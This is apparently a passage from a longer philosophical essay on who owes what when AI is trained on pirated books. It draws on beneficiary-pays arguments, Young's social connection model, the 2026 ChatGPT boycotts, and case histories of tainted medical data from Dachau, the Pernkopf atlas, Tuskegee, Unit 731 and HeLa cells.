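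To tell the two explanations apart, Knight adds a person who is exactly as poor as the victim, but through natural misfortune. Suppose each of them has $10,000 a year, and a beneficiary can give up $10,000 a year. Under the beneficiary principle, all of it goes to the victim, who ends up with $20,000 while the other person still has $10,000. Knight would rather they had $15,000 each. He also adds a bystander who is as rich as the beneficiary, but through natural talent, and asks why the bystander should pay nothing.

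Suppose a lab copies a novelist's books to train its chatbots, and she loses half her income to them. Another novelist, whose books nobody copied, loses just as much to the same chatbots. One hospital saves $200,000 by using the lab's model, and another saves the same amount by using one trained on licensed data. If the aim is to help struggling writers, it is odd to help only the novelist whose books the lab copied and to charge only the hospital that uses the lab's model.

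But that isn't the only aim. A best-selling novelist has as good a claim to payment for a copied book as a poor one, just as the owner of a stolen bicycle can ask for it back even if she has three others. Barry and Wiens similarly object that Knight cannot explain why a beneficiary owes *this* victim rather than anyone who has been unlucky. Knight would answer that we can't assume existing property rights are just. That worry is serious for inherited estates and old fortunes, but less so for a novelist's pay for her own novel.

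Huseby (2015), in *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, rejects the beneficiary principle, both for climate change and in general. The principle gives moral weight to what Duus-Otterström calls a "common source", the fact that one person's gain and another's loss came from the same act. Huseby and Knight both doubt that this matters in itself. Their doubt seems right when the connection is distant, as it was for Bill and Susan in the café, but less convincing when one person's gain is money that another should have received.

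### What each party would owe

The amounts depend on whether we compare the actual world with one where the lab paid for the books or one where it never made the model. Either comparison needs a few more figures for the invented chain. We assume that all the authors would have agreed to a licence, and that the lab would have recovered $110,000 of the fees by charging the firm more. The firm in turn would have charged the hospital $10,000 more. The model earns the lab $80 million in total and costs the authors $20 million in lost sales. The nurse's ten hours were unpaid overtime, which she values at $40 an hour. To keep the sums simple, we leave out everyone else who uses the model.

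Three rules could then determine what each party owes:

- *Whole loss*: anyone who committed the wrong or gained from it owes the authors' entire loss, though the authors can collect it only once.
- *Full gain*: each party gives up everything it gained.
- *Proportional share*: each party pays part of the loss, equal to the loss × its own gain ÷ everyone's gains added together.

If the lab had paid for the books, the authors would have had 50 million dollars in fees, so that is their loss. Their lost sales do not count, because a licensed model would have taken those too. In dollars, each party would owe:

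| Party | Whole loss | Full gain | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 50,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Lab | 50,000,000 | 49,890,000 | 49,890,000 |
| Firm | 50,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Hospital | 50,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nurse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nurse owes nothing because a licensed model would have saved her the same ten hours. The full gain and the proportional share are the same because the gains add up to the fee the authors never received.

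If the lab had never made the model, there would have been no licence fees either, and the authors' loss is the 20 million dollars in sales. With the shares rounded to the nearest hundred, the amounts become:

| Party | Whole loss | Full gain | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 20,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Lab | 20,000,000 | 80,000,000 | 19,464,600 |
| Firm | 20,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 486,600 |
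| Hospital | 20,000,000 | 200,000 | 48,700 |
| Nurse | 20,000,000 | 400 | 100 |

A rule that charges a nurse 20 million dollars for ten hours of overtime can't be right, and Butt calls the general version of it a nonsense. The rule makes sense only for the builder and the lab, who did the copying. The other two rules have the opposite defect, because under them the builder owes nothing. A duty based on gain can add to wrongdoers' duties but can't replace them.

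The hospital's bill under those two rules ranges from 10,000 to 200,000 dollars, so the choice of comparison affects the amount more than most of the philosophical arguments do. Butt treats that choice as a separate question, but suggests that the right comparison will remove the automatic effects of the injustice and leave people answerable for what they did afterwards. Here the injustice was taking the books without permission, and making a language model was not in itself unjust. That favours comparing the actual world with one in which the lab paid for the books. This comparison also leaves the firm with most of its 2 million dollars, which it earned largely by its own work on the nursing manuals.

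This works for authors who would have sold a licence, but some would have refused at any price. For one such novelist, the right comparison is with a model trained without her book. That model would be almost exactly as good, so nobody gains more than a few cents from her book. If all 100,000 authors had refused, though, there might have been no model worth buying. The hospital's debt to her therefore depends on what other novelists would have done, which seems strange. She may value a promise to stop using the book more than any payment.

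Compared with a world in which the lab never made the model, the full gains come to more than 82 million dollars, about four times what the authors lost. Compensation can't justify paying them the difference. Anwander mentions a principle that might, which is that people who contribute to something valuable should share in what it earns. But that principle doesn't depend on injustice, so authors who licensed their books cheaply could also use it to ask for more.

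On Butt's view, these sums are upper limits, and the wrongdoers pay first. If the lab pays 50 million dollars, the firm and the hospital owe nothing. If neither the lab nor the builder can pay anything, the firm and the hospital together owe at most 110,000 dollars, or 1.10 dollars a book. When the beneficiaries' gains don't cover the loss, one possibility Goodin and Barry (2014) discuss in *Benefiting from the wrongdoing of others* is to make up the rest from public funds.

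### Gains that nobody can hand back

The nurse can't hand over ten hours, and the builder can't give the authors his standing among researchers. Butt would ask what the benefit is worth to the person who has it, as with the driveway. Courts are wary of valuing benefits this way because people can easily deny that they wanted them. A nurse who thinks best about her patients while writing her notes by hand might truthfully say that the software didn't benefit her. Butt accepts that the duty may therefore be hard to enforce, and asks people to assess their own gains honestly. He also thinks gains are easier to measure for organisations than for individuals.

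That isn't always so. Suppose the hospital's 200,000 dollars is the value of the time that nurses now spend with patients, rather than a saving on wages. If only money counts, the hospital and the nurse would no longer appear in the second table. Under the proportional rule, the lab's share would rise by about 47,600 dollars and the firm's by about 1,200. The hospital would save 48,700 dollars, and the authors would receive the same amount as before. Whether such benefits count therefore matters to the hospital but hardly at all to the authors, unless the lab can't pay.

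Giving up a benefit might also mean giving up the model, and regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete theirs. The hospital could lose far more than it gained if it has trained its staff on the software and planned its shifts around it. Barry and Wiens accept that innocent people who have rearranged their lives around a benefit may owe less, or occasionally nothing. But they deny this defence to anyone who suspected something was wrong when they received the benefit. The firm therefore can't use it, because it had read the press reports. The hospital had a general suspicion of AI companies, so it falls somewhere between the firm and an innocent recipient.

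### Young on sharing responsibility

These sums were possible because the chain has five parties and one list of books. Nobody could do them for billions of web pages, several competing labs and hundreds of millions of users, and Young's approach does not require them. "Responsibility and Global Justice" (2006) discusses clothes made in sweatshops, where workers suffer although many of the people involved follow the accepted rules. Factory owners say they would lose their contracts if they paid more, brands answer to their shareholders, and shoppers buy what they can afford. Each could blame another, and poor governments could fairly say they are afraid of losing the factories.

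Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model, in which we identify the people who caused a harm and hold them accountable for it. She keeps this model for clear wrongs and adds a *social connection model*, in which everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is forward-looking, so having it is not the same as being to blame. People can meet it only by acting with others.

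It does not fall equally on everyone. Young proposes four considerations for deciding what to do:

- *Power*: people should concentrate on the parts of the system they can influence.
- *Privilege*: people who do well out of the system can afford to do more about it.
- *Interest*: people whom the system harms have the most reason to change it, and often know best how it works.
- *Collective ability*: people who already belong to an organisation can act together more easily than people who don't.

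Its power and privilege both give the lab a share of the responsibility. The hospital has some power over its supplier and has saved a good deal of money. The authors have the strongest interest in change, so Young would say they share the responsibility too, which can sound like blaming the victim. She means that a campaign without them would probably fail, and that others should support them. The nurse has almost no power over the lab, but she may belong to a union that bargains with the hospital and could ask for a say in which software the hospital buys. A freelance translator who has gained far more from the same model may have no organisation to join.

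Benefits play a different role here than they do for Butt. The hospital's 200,000 dollars is a reason to expect more effort from it, not a debt to 100,000 particular people. Someone who accepts Anwander's or Knight's objection can agree with that.

The model suits scraping better than piracy. When many companies download web pages because their competitors do, and the law is unclear, it may be impossible to tell which of them caused a particular writer's loss. But the builder and the lab copied known books from a known pirate library, so the authors can ask them to pay. Letting them describe the copying as a problem for society as a whole would be a mistake.

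Buddeberg applies Young's approach to AI and finds that the people who label training data work in conditions much like those in the sweatshops Young discusses. They have very short contracts, long hours and constant surveillance, and companies can easily move the work to another country. But AI has become very hard to avoid, while most shoppers can do without a cheap shirt, and far fewer AI users than shoppers know about the labour behind what they use. These differences weaken the case for blaming users, but users still have Young's kind of responsibility, which doesn't depend on having a good alternative.

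Buddeberg also draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who thought that people share a responsibility for noticing problems and making sure somebody takes them on. A large hospital can fail to meet this responsibility without anyone refusing to do anything. The IT department thinks training data is a legal matter, the lawyers think the supplier has dealt with it, and the supplier has never asked the lab. A manager who puts one person in charge of asking about the training data has already done much of what Apel would want.

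In her foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum objects that someone who has a responsibility to act and doesn't is surely at fault after enough time. Under a purely forward-looking account, the hospital would escape blame every year, as long as it still had something to do the next year. Her objection seems right, and Young could accept it without giving up much. The hospital is not to blame for the copying, but it may be to blame if it is still silent about it in five years.

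### Whether blaming users protects companies

In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that criticising individuals for using AI takes pressure off companies and governments. They mention fans who turned on Taylor Swift over the alleged use of AI in a music video, and critics who called Greta Thunberg a hypocrite for using plastic bottles. Companies can exploit this habit by adding a small notice that a chatbot makes mistakes, which leaves the user to check its answers. Nearly half of American workers say they hide their use of AI to avoid being judged, and workers who hide it are unlikely to organise a campaign about it.

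Maitra and colleagues doubt that people can simply blame users and companies at once, because public attention is limited. They cite research on climate debates in which talk of personal responsibility and talk of political change tended to crowd each other out. They also cite the philosopher Matej Cíbik, who says that campaigns against slavery achieved more when they aimed to abolish the institution than when they aimed to free particular slaves.

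This is a good reason not to shame the nurse. It is a much weaker reason not to shame the hospital, which has lawyers and a budget and is often the only customer in the chain that a supplier will listen to. It also does not count against Young, who wants people to pressure institutions instead of examining their own consciences. Maitra and colleagues say they value refusal, including collective refusal, and object only to expecting it of individuals. It is still disputed whether asking users to do anything at all distracts from the companies. The climate research makes that plausible, but a campaign that asks users to sign a demand for licences keeps attention on the company, unlike a lecture about personal habits.

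### The boycotts of 2026

Two campaigns in 2026 offer a partial test, though their main complaint was not about training data. QuitGPT and Resist and Unsubscribe asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, mainly because ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, had dealings with the US military and the Trump administration.

In *Quitting ChatGPT changes nothing*, Ciriello argues that campaigns to quit ChatGPT let institutions avoid responsibility by turning a political problem into a consumer choice. He finds fault with each of the obvious alternatives, including military or intelligence work at Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. He adds that leaving a platform is hard when colleagues and services depend on it, and that another app may run on the same infrastructure. He would rather governments broke up dominant companies and built public AI systems.

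Ciriello's historical example partly supports his opponents. The boycott of Nestlé in the 1970s forced changes in how companies sold infant formula, but he points out that the world's food system is still unjust. The boycotters, however, had a specific demand, much narrower than reforming the food system, and they largely won it.

We can learn little from the campaigns of 2026 about whether a boycott could change how labs obtain books. A company that loses customers over a military contract learns that they dislike the contract, which gives it no reason to start buying licences. Ciriello describes Claude as the product that presents itself as the ethical option, but someone who moved to it because of OpenAI's military ties would have been giving money to Anthropic, which had pirated books itself. A person can reasonably decide that war matters more than copyright, but switching for that reason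 does nothing for the authors whose books were pirated.

A boycott over training data would need a demand that a lab could meet and outsiders could check, such as publishing a list of its datasets and paying for any pirated books among them. It would also need an alternative that meets the same standard, or customers would only be switching to another model trained on pirated books. A group of hospitals could organise a boycott more easily than their nurses could, because hospitals buy in bulk and renew their contracts on known dates.

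## Case histories: data from Nazi experiments and other medical atrocities

A hospital can pressure its supplier or join a boycott because the lab will go on to train other models. Doctors who use the results of Nazi experiments can't do either, because the experimenters are dead. Using the results today doesn't pay the experimenters or give them a reason to continue, so if it is still wrong, it must be for some reason other than helping them.

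Nazi medical research had more than 15,000 confirmed victims and probably over twice that many in total, according to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*. Most of the argument about using the results concerns one set of experiments, in which doctors at the Dachau concentration camp froze prisoners.

### The Dachau experiments and the people who cited them

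By 1942 the German air force had lost many pilots who came down in the North Sea. Some died of cold in the water, and others died after a ship picked them up. Experiments on animals suggested that rapid warming in a hot bath was the best treatment, although the usual advice was to warm people slowly. The air force wanted to know whether rapid warming worked on humans.

*Nazi Hypothermia Research*, by the American physiologist Pozos, describes how Nazi doctors put prisoners, some naked and some in flying suits, into a tank of water at 2 to 12 degrees Celsius. The doctors recorded the prisoners' temperature, heartbeat and blood chemistry as they cooled, then tried to revive them with hot baths, blankets, massage, heated sleeping bags and the body heat of women prisoners, whom they forced to take part. Leo Alexander, the American army doctor who investigated the experiments, counted at least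 13 deaths. A technician who had worked on the experiments said that 80 to 90 of the 280 to 300 prisoners died.

Alexander found the records in June 1945 among papers that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had hidden in a mine. They horrified him, but he thought Sigmund Rascher, one of the doctors in charge, had apparently settled how to treat people suffering from exposure to cold. He recommended that American rescue services immediately adopt hot baths as a treatment. The US government declassified his report in 1946, hoping it would help science and industry.

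The Los Angeles Times' *Can Evil Beget Good?* reported in 1988 that at least 45 articles published after the war drew on or cited data from Nazi experiments, most of them about hypothermia. A physiologist writing about survival at sea used the Dachau results in 1946. In 1955 a team at a children's hospital in Washington cited them at length in work on cooling patients for heart surgery, and urged others to look for more in captured Nazi documents. John Hayward, a Canadian researcher, used the Dachau results in 1983 to test survival suits for fishing boats. In NZPA-AP's *Scientists use data from Nazi human experiments*, he said he would rather not rely on them, but that no others existed or ever would "in an ethical world".

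Most readers of these articles could not have known they were reading about Nazi experiments. Gillam, a clinical ethicist in Melbourne, points out that the articles usually cited a paper by Leo Alexander in the files of an intelligence subcommittee. A reader who saw it in a footnote could easily have taken it for a report on rescued airmen.

Pozos was the first scientist to ask publicly whether using the Dachau data was acceptable. He studied hypothermia at the University of Minnesota by lowering volunteers into icy water, but he could not let their temperature fall by more than about 2 degrees. About 1,000 Americans a year were dying of exposure, and only the Dachau report described what happens to people who get much colder. When he raised the question in 1988, some people invited him to give talks and others told him he was risking his career. A Dachau survivor with two friends who had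 been through Rascher's experiments had no objection to using the results. A man whose grandmother had died in a camp challenged researchers to keep photographs of the victims beside the data and see how long they could keep working. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected Pozos's proposal to publish the data openly.

That spring, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency faced a similar question about data from Nazi experiments with phosgene, a poison gas. Twenty-two of the agency's scientists wrote to him with their concerns, though they disagreed about whether anyone should ever use such data. Within three days he had banned the data from the agency's report on the gas.

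### Whether the Dachau data were worth using

In 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times, some scientists thought the data were flawed but still valuable, while others said the prisoners had been too ill to give accurate readings. In *Nazi Science*, Robert Berger (1990), a surgeon in Boston, examined how the doctors had carried out the experiments and found critical shortcomings in their content and credibility. These included evidence that the experimenters had falsified data, according to The Forward's *Robert Berger, Doctor Who Discredited Nazi Medical Research, Dies at 86*. Rascher was certainly capable of falsifying data, since he had also made grand claims for a fake medicine of his own. According to NOVA, even Alexander eventually decided that the results were undependable.

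Pozos defends at least part of the work. Trained physiologists worked with Rascher, and one of them was the main author of the report. The results for prisoners who survived resembled records of American airmen rescued from cold water. Later experiments on volunteers confirmed two of the findings, that lying next to another person is a poor way to warm up and that alcohol doesn't change how fast people cool.

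This helps the case for using the data less than it seems to. We no longer need the Dachau data for findings that volunteers have confirmed. Only the Dachau data cover people close to death, but to use them we would have to trust the experimenters. Some of their results are hard to believe, such as the claim that people lost heat about as fast in water at 12 degrees as in water at 2. Many of the prisoners were also emaciated, and emaciated people cool faster, so the figures may not apply to a healthy fisherman. A Russian scientist had already reported in 1894 that rapid warming saved animals, so even the hot bath was not a new discovery. Pozos himself says that the doctors could have learned most of what they learned from volunteers, without killing anyone.

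Berger (1994), in *Ethics in scientific communication*, goes further and calls the data worthless. He complains that scientists endorsed them for almost 50 years without examining them carefully, and that many may have cited each other instead of reading the original. Ethicists then debated whether it was right to use the data to save lives, though nobody had shown that the data would do so. He advises scientists to check the quality of the work before asking anyone whether using it is ethical. This advice seems right, and following it would have prevented much anguish.

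Berger's article annoyed some people who agreed with its conclusion. *Nazi science* (1991), a letter to the journal that published it, objected that the journal had printed the data it was supposed to ban. But checking a result is different from relying on it, and nobody could have shown that the experiments were unreliable without discussing them.

Gillam argues that bad data come from bad study design, not from bad character. She disagrees with the journal's editor, who came close to saying that wicked people always do bad science when he asked how anyone could believe data from such a source. If that were true, we could discard their work without losing anything, but one anatomy book from the same period strongly supports Gillam's view.

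### The Pernkopf atlas

Eduard Pernkopf, a committed Nazi who ran the anatomy institute at the University of Vienna, published the first volume of his atlas of the human body in 1937. His artists painted dissected bodies in great detail, and some of them worked swastikas or SS runes into their signatures. During the war the institute received the bodies of at least 1,377 people the regime had executed, many of them for resisting it. Many of the paintings probably show these people.

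The publisher stopped printing the atlas in 1994. *Body of evidence* recounts that three years later, the university wrote to libraries that owned copies, explaining this history and leaving them to decide "whether and in what way" to use the atlas. One library moved its copies to its history of medicine collection.

Some surgeons still find the atlas useful. Susan Mackinnon, a nerve surgeon in St. Louis, keeps it open during surgery and says nothing else is as clear. *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions Related to the Legacies of the Holocaust* (Schweikart and Chaet, 2021) describes an operation in which the atlas helped a surgeon treat a patient with unbearable nerve pain. The patient was then free of pain for the first time in years.

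Mackinnon and a colleague asked whether they could keep using the pictures. Joseph Polak, a Boston rabbi who had survived Bergen-Belsen as a child, answered in what became known as the Vienna Protocol, which Seidelman, Elbaum and Hildebrandt (2017) published in *How to Deal with Holocaust Era Human Remains*. Jewish law forbids people to benefit from the dead. The ban covers even remains smaller than an olive, which most authorities say nobody is obliged to bury, and Polak thinks it would normally cover the drawings too. But the duty to save life overrides the ban, so most authorities would let a surgeon use the atlas to help save a life. Some would also allow it in medical teaching.

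Polak adds the condition that users must tell everyone exactly what the drawings are. He takes it from an Israeli chief rabbi's ruling about sacks of earth that contained the remains of murdered Jews. The rabbi said the sacks should have their own grave, under a massive monument explaining what lay there. Polak thinks openness about the atlas would likewise give the dead some of the dignity they are owed.

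He permits using the atlas only when it is needed, and that need is open to doubt. Most nerve surgeons manage without it. About 1,000 people a year leave their bodies to the medical university in Vienna, where surgeons can use them to rehearse difficult operations. Nerves also vary so much from person to person that even an excellent picture can mislead. One picture that admirers chose to show the atlas's quality has a thigh nerve following a very unusual path.

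Withdrawing the atlas would not end its use, because illustrators copied some of the pictures for other textbooks. A student who learns from one of these copies cannot meet Polak's condition if nobody has told her where the picture came from. Better provenance records would help. Historians thought the institute's registers of the bodies it received were lost, until most of them turned up in 2019 while staff were clearing out a library. They run from 1924, with a gap between 1940 and 1942, according to *The Mortuary Registers at the Viennese Anatomical Institute (1924–1959)*. Nobody can match a painting to a particular person, but the registers may help historians say more about who these people were.

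### When doctors may use tainted data

The American Medical Association has a rule for tainted data, meaning data whose collection wronged the people they came from. Under its Opinion 7.2.2, doctors should "virtually never" publish the results of experiments such as those of the Nazis. It allows an exception only if rigorous analysis has validated the data, no other data of the kind exist, and people would certainly die without them. Anyone who relies on the exception should:

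- disclose that the studies fell short of modern ethical standards;
- describe clearly what was unethical about them;
- give compelling ethical reasons for using the data;
- pay respect to the victims.

The Dachau data fail the first test if Berger is right. The atlas passes it but probably fails the others, since surgeons have alternatives and the patient in St. Louis was in terrible pain but not dying. The Opinion seems too strict here. It would be odd to leave someone in agony out of respect for people the Nazis killed, and hardly anything in medicine is certain to save a life. But the rule concerns experiments and may never have been meant for drawings.

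Arthur Caplan, the bioethicist whom Pozos first consulted, at first took a more permissive view, writing that "the prevention of a death outweighs the protection of a memory." In a 1988 newspaper column, he argued that scientists should be able to use the Dachau data if they explained where it came from and gave the experimenters no credit. He also wanted the data to be hard to find.

Caplan (2021), in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, is more worried about what happens after people use such information. If it is useful, it becomes part of medical knowledge without comment, and people then overlook where it came from because science is respectable. He wants teachers, authors and editors to keep mentioning the source and to think carefully even about whether to call what happened "research". This view is better than his earlier wish to make the data difficult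 to find, and the two are hard to reconcile, since people soon forget what they never come across.

According to Gillam, when people suffer a serious wrong, society owes them recognition that it was wrong, a real effort to punish whoever did it, and compensation. Society also has a duty not to forget or whitewash what happened. She thinks that if society has broadly met these obligations, using the data might be permissible where it could do some good, provided that users are completely open about the source and clearly condemn how the experimenters obtained it. The citations from the 1950s to the 1980s fail this test because they gave readers no idea of the source.

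Gillam's view has the advantage of making permission depend on how the victims have been treated, not only on how useful the data are. But this condition is hard to meet. After the war the American government brought in German scientists who may have been involved in lethal experiments, because it wanted their help against the Soviet Union. This makes it doubtful that the government had met its obligations to the victims when its own researchers began to cite the data.

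The objection to data from Nazi experiments is to their use, just as someone might refuse to buy a violin because it was stolen. Some people think that no special conditions are necessary, because a number is neither good nor evil and a body temperature is the same whoever measured it. Their premise is true, but it does not answer this objection. Even a person who cares only about results might want scientists to remain uncomfortable about data from Dachau, if that discomfort helps to protect people from similar treatment.

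Others would add the condition that scientists use tainted data only if the victims' relatives, descendants or wider community will benefit and the experimenters' families will not. Excluding the experimenters' families is sensible, particularly where someone might patent the results. Requiring a benefit to the victims' relatives or community is less useful for the Dachau data. The victims there included Jews, Roma, Poles, Russians and Catholic priests, and a better treatment for hypothermia would help their descendants along with everyone else at risk of it, so the requirement would rule out very little.

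### Tuskegee and Unit 731

That condition makes more sense for the Tuskegee study, whose victims all came from one community. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis, continuing long after penicillin had become an effective treatment. The data came from leaving people ill, so the wrong lasted as long as the study did. The researchers published papers about the men during those years. Unlike Hayward, a doctor who read one in 1960 and looked forward to the next could have objected while there was still time to treat the men. Some of them lived to see the study exposed, and in 1974 the government agreed to pay 10 million dollars to survivors and families.

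Unit 731 was a Japanese army unit that infected prisoners in occupied China with plague, anthrax and other diseases. After the war, American officials gave its commander, Shiro Ishii, and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in exchange for their results. The officials had no part in the experiments and could not have caused them. But the immunity was not theirs to give, since on Gillam's account the victims were owed a serious attempt to punish the people responsible. Granting it was a separate wrong, which the officials committed as principals.

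The bargain also shows the difference between finding data and giving something in exchange for them. Hayward used a report that was already in libraries, and nobody at Dachau gained from his use of it. The firm in the invented chain pays the lab that copied the books. In this respect, though in almost no other, the firm is more like the American officials than like Hayward.

### Why using the data still seems wrong

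None of the accounts of complicity makes Hayward an accomplice. He shared the air force doctors' aim of keeping people alive in cold water, but he could not intend to do his part in something that had ended forty years earlier, so he does not meet Kutz's condition for complicity. He contributed nothing to the experiments, so Lepora and Goodin would not count him as complicit either. Donohue requires the wrong to come after the failure to object, and here the wrong came first. Citing such work might encourage other researchers to behave badly, but that would be complicity in what they did, not in what happened at Dachau.

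Yet many people feel that something is wrong with using the data, even some who think it is justified. One possible reason is that using the data seems to endorse the experiments. That could explain the unease about the Washington heart surgeons, who cited the experiments appreciatively and without comment. It explains less well why people are disturbed by Mackinnon's use of the atlas. She has been open about where it came from, and a surgeon who looks at a picture during an operation isn't endorsing what the Nazis did.

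We benefit from some crimes without much discomfort, so benefiting from a crime may not be what makes using the Nazi data troubling. Gillam mentions murder victims who become organ donors. During the war, Jewish doctors in the Warsaw Ghetto recorded the starvation around them in detail, and scientists later published their work. Anyone who learns about hunger from it benefits from what the Nazis did, just as Hayward did. Some people may feel uneasy about that too, but reading it seems much closer to honouring the victims than to exploiting them.

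In both of these cases, someone on the victims' side offered what others then used. Organ donors or their families agree to the donation, and the doctors in the ghetto were themselves victims who wanted people to know. The prisoners at Dachau offered nothing. The experimenters treated them as material, and a scientist who plots his own cooling curve beside one from the experimenters' report is still treating them that way. Pozos eventually came to this view, and now thinks that scientists should not use the data as a benchmark because doing so implies that the victims were "physiological entities, not human beings".

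Disrespect to the dead explains more of the cases than endorsement or benefit does. People can disrespect the dead even in private, and concern about disrespect helps explain why Polak wants people to know whose bodies the drawings show. It also explains why survivors' opinions seemed to matter so much in 1988, even though they had no special knowledge of hypothermia. Some philosophers hold that dignity depends on control over one's own life, and suggest that families or other representatives should therefore control the data.

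Even if the dead can't be hurt, it may still be possible to wrong them. Most people would think it wrong to break a promise to a dying friend, even though he would never find out. A more serious difficulty is that people disagree about what respect requires. Several survivors wanted scientists to use the data so that some good might come of it, while others thought any use was an insult. A surgeon who uses the atlas and openly acknowledges whose bodies it shows may well treat them with more respect than a librarian who quietly throws it away.

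If disrespect is the main problem, a person who uses the data thoughtlessly commits her own wrong, much smaller than murder, and is not an accomplice in what the Nazis did. This also explains why a few honest sentences can make such a difference. They can do much to show respect, even though they could not reduce anyone's share in a killing.

The atlas is a clear counterexample to the claim that wicked people cannot produce accurate work. The citations of Alexander's report show that respectable journals can circulate tainted data for decades with hardly anyone objecting. But what scientists did or felt cannot prove that they were right. The cases are also famous for their horror, so someone who recoils from the Dachau report may find it hard to tell whether he is reacting to the use of the data or just to the murders.

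### How far the comparison with AI goes

These cases are hard to apply to AI because copying a novel is nothing like freezing a man to death. A campaigner who compares the two will offend people and probably lose the argument. A hospital might also misuse the comparison by reasoning that if surgeons may use pictures of murdered people, it may use a model trained on pirated novels. The permission for surgeons rested on a patient's urgent need, while the hospital's model saves a nurse some paperwork. Using the product of a lesser wrong presumably takes less justification, but the cases don't show how much less.

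Apart from seriousness, the biggest difference is that wrongfully copied books are replaceable. Nobody could repeat the Dachau experiments ethically, which is why Hayward felt he had no choice but to use the data. A lab can buy a licence for exactly the same text if the author is willing, so it can hardly ever claim that no other data exist. The hospital might be able to claim that it has no alternative, if every model good enough for its wards has a similar history. It should still take Berger's advice and find out whether the model helps its patients before citing their welfare as a reason to keep it.

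Most of the authors are also alive, or have heirs who are easy to find. Openness and respect are nearly all that anyone can offer the dead, but they are a poor substitute for paying living authors. A lab that publicly thanked 100,000 novelists without paying them would only make them angrier. Authors can also speak for themselves, and they would probably disagree with one another as much as the survivors did. One author's permission would not settle the matter for the rest, just as the Dachau survivor's letter did not settle it for the man who had lost his grandmother.

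Openness is harder with AI. Hayward could have explained in one sentence where his figures came from. The hospital could perhaps name the pirate library, but nobody can say which of the 100,000 authors helped to produce a particular handover note. For a model trained on billions of web pages, even a complete list of sources would be too long for anyone to read. Caplan fears that tainted information will silently disappear into general knowledge, which is close to what happens in training.

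Dataset builders can still be open about whole datasets, and the University of Vienna's letter to libraries shows one way to do it. A builder who discovered a problem could write to everyone known to have downloaded the data, explain what was wrong and ask them to tell anyone who had built on it. Copies of the atlas still existed after the letter, but the librarians who received the letter could no longer say they hadn't known.

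The medical cases are most useful as a guide to training AI on images of child sexual abuse, where the wrong is also very grave. The Opinion's strict tests seem about right for such images, and an AI developer would clearly fail them, because a model that reads pathology slides can be trained without these images. Unlike the people in Pernkopf's atlas, the victims may still be alive, so the model's output could harm them again.

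## Case histories: cell lines, tissue and transplant research

A scientist who wanted the Dachau data had to look them up in a report. Cells spread more easily, because laboratories can grow more of them, send them to colleagues and make products with them. If a doctor took the first cells wrongfully, patients may depend on them decades later without knowing of the person they came from. Something similar happens when companies copy a trained model and build it into their software.

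### HeLa cells

In 1951 Henrietta Lacks, a black woman with cervical cancer, went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, where doctors took cells from her tumour without telling her. She died later that year, aged 31. The Lawyers' Committee (2023), a civil rights organisation that supported her family in court, repeats the family's allegation that the doctors cut out the tissue while she was unconscious, for no medical reason, and left her infertile.

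Human cells usually stop dividing eventually in the laboratory, but hers didn't. Scientists called them HeLa cells, and laboratories around the world adopted them, according to *Significant Research Advances Enabled by HeLa Cells*, a history by the US National Institutes of Health. The cells grow so vigorously that they got into other cultures and took over, and some scientists unknowingly studied HeLa cells for years. Many companies have patented ways of using the cells, according to Insurance Journal (2026), but Johns Hopkins says it never sold or profited from them. In this respect the hospital resembles the builder in the invented chain, who gave his dataset away.

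In March 2013 a team at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Germany published the DNA sequence of a HeLa line without asking Lacks's family. Her descendants share much of her DNA, so the sequence could reveal things about their health. They objected, and the team took the data down. Under an agreement the family reached with the NIH that August, researchers who want the sequence must apply, explain how they will use it and acknowledge the family in anything they publish. Two of the six members of the panel that reviewed applications were from the family.

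The family got no money, and laboratories could still use the cells themselves as before. Nobody could undo the operation of 1951, but the agreement did address the part of the wrong that was still going on, which was that publishing the sequence exposed living people. The voice actor whose recordings let a speech system imitate her is in a similar position, and she too might care more about deciding who uses her voice than about being paid.

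### Suing companies that never took the cells

Lacks's estate began asking for money in 2021. Law360's *Henrietta Lacks' Family Still Seeks Justice For 'Immortal' Cells* (2024) describes three suits against Thermo Fisher Scientific, Ultragenyx, Novartis and Viatris. None of these companies took the cells, but the estate claims they unjustly enriched themselves by using them.

ABA Journal's *Judge allows unjust enrichment suit for use of cancer patient's immortal cells* discusses the three parts of a Maryland unjust enrichment claim in connection with Ultragenyx. Lacks must have conferred a benefit on the company, the company must have known of the benefit, and it must be unfair for the company to keep it without paying. Fierce Pharma's *'Like a dairy farm treats cows'* reports the estate's argument on knowledge, which is that scientists had long understood that the cells came from experiments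 on black patients, even before most of them knew Lacks's name. The Lawyers' Committee adds that the gain is unjust because of both what the doctors did and the historic conditions that made it possible to take the cells. That brings the argument close to Young's, although the remedy is still a payment to one family.

In 2024 Judge Deborah Boardman refused to dismiss the case against Ultragenyx. Her ruling shows that a company can face such a claim even if it had no part in the original wrong, but not that Ultragenyx owes anything, because at that stage she had to assume that the estate's allegations were true. The estate wants Ultragenyx's profits from the cells and an end to any use it has not authorised. It also wants the company to hold its HeLa cells in trust, according to pharmaphorum's *Ultragenyx is latest biotech sued over HeLa cell use*.

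Ultragenyx replies that it has used the cells in research but has never sold a consumer product made from them or earned "one cent of profit" from them. Ultragenyx's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a report to investors, shows that the company as a whole lost 277 million dollars in the first half of the year. If the company owed only its profits, it might owe nothing, and so might an AI lab that loses money on every subscription. But a company can gain from something without making a profit overall. The lab in the invented chain saved 50 million dollars in licence fees, which is a gain even if the lab loses money overall.

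Ultragenyx also says the family waited too long. Maryland allows three years for such claims, and in a 1997 documentary Lacks's grandson talked about consulting lawyers. The estate relies on an obscure 1938 law, as Greene explains in *Novartis quietly settles Henrietta Lacks suit as family’s legal push gains steam*. Under that law, a company that does business within Maryland without registering there can't use the time limit as a defence. Boardman accepted this argument in 2025, provided the estate can prove the facts, and an appeals court declined to intervene.

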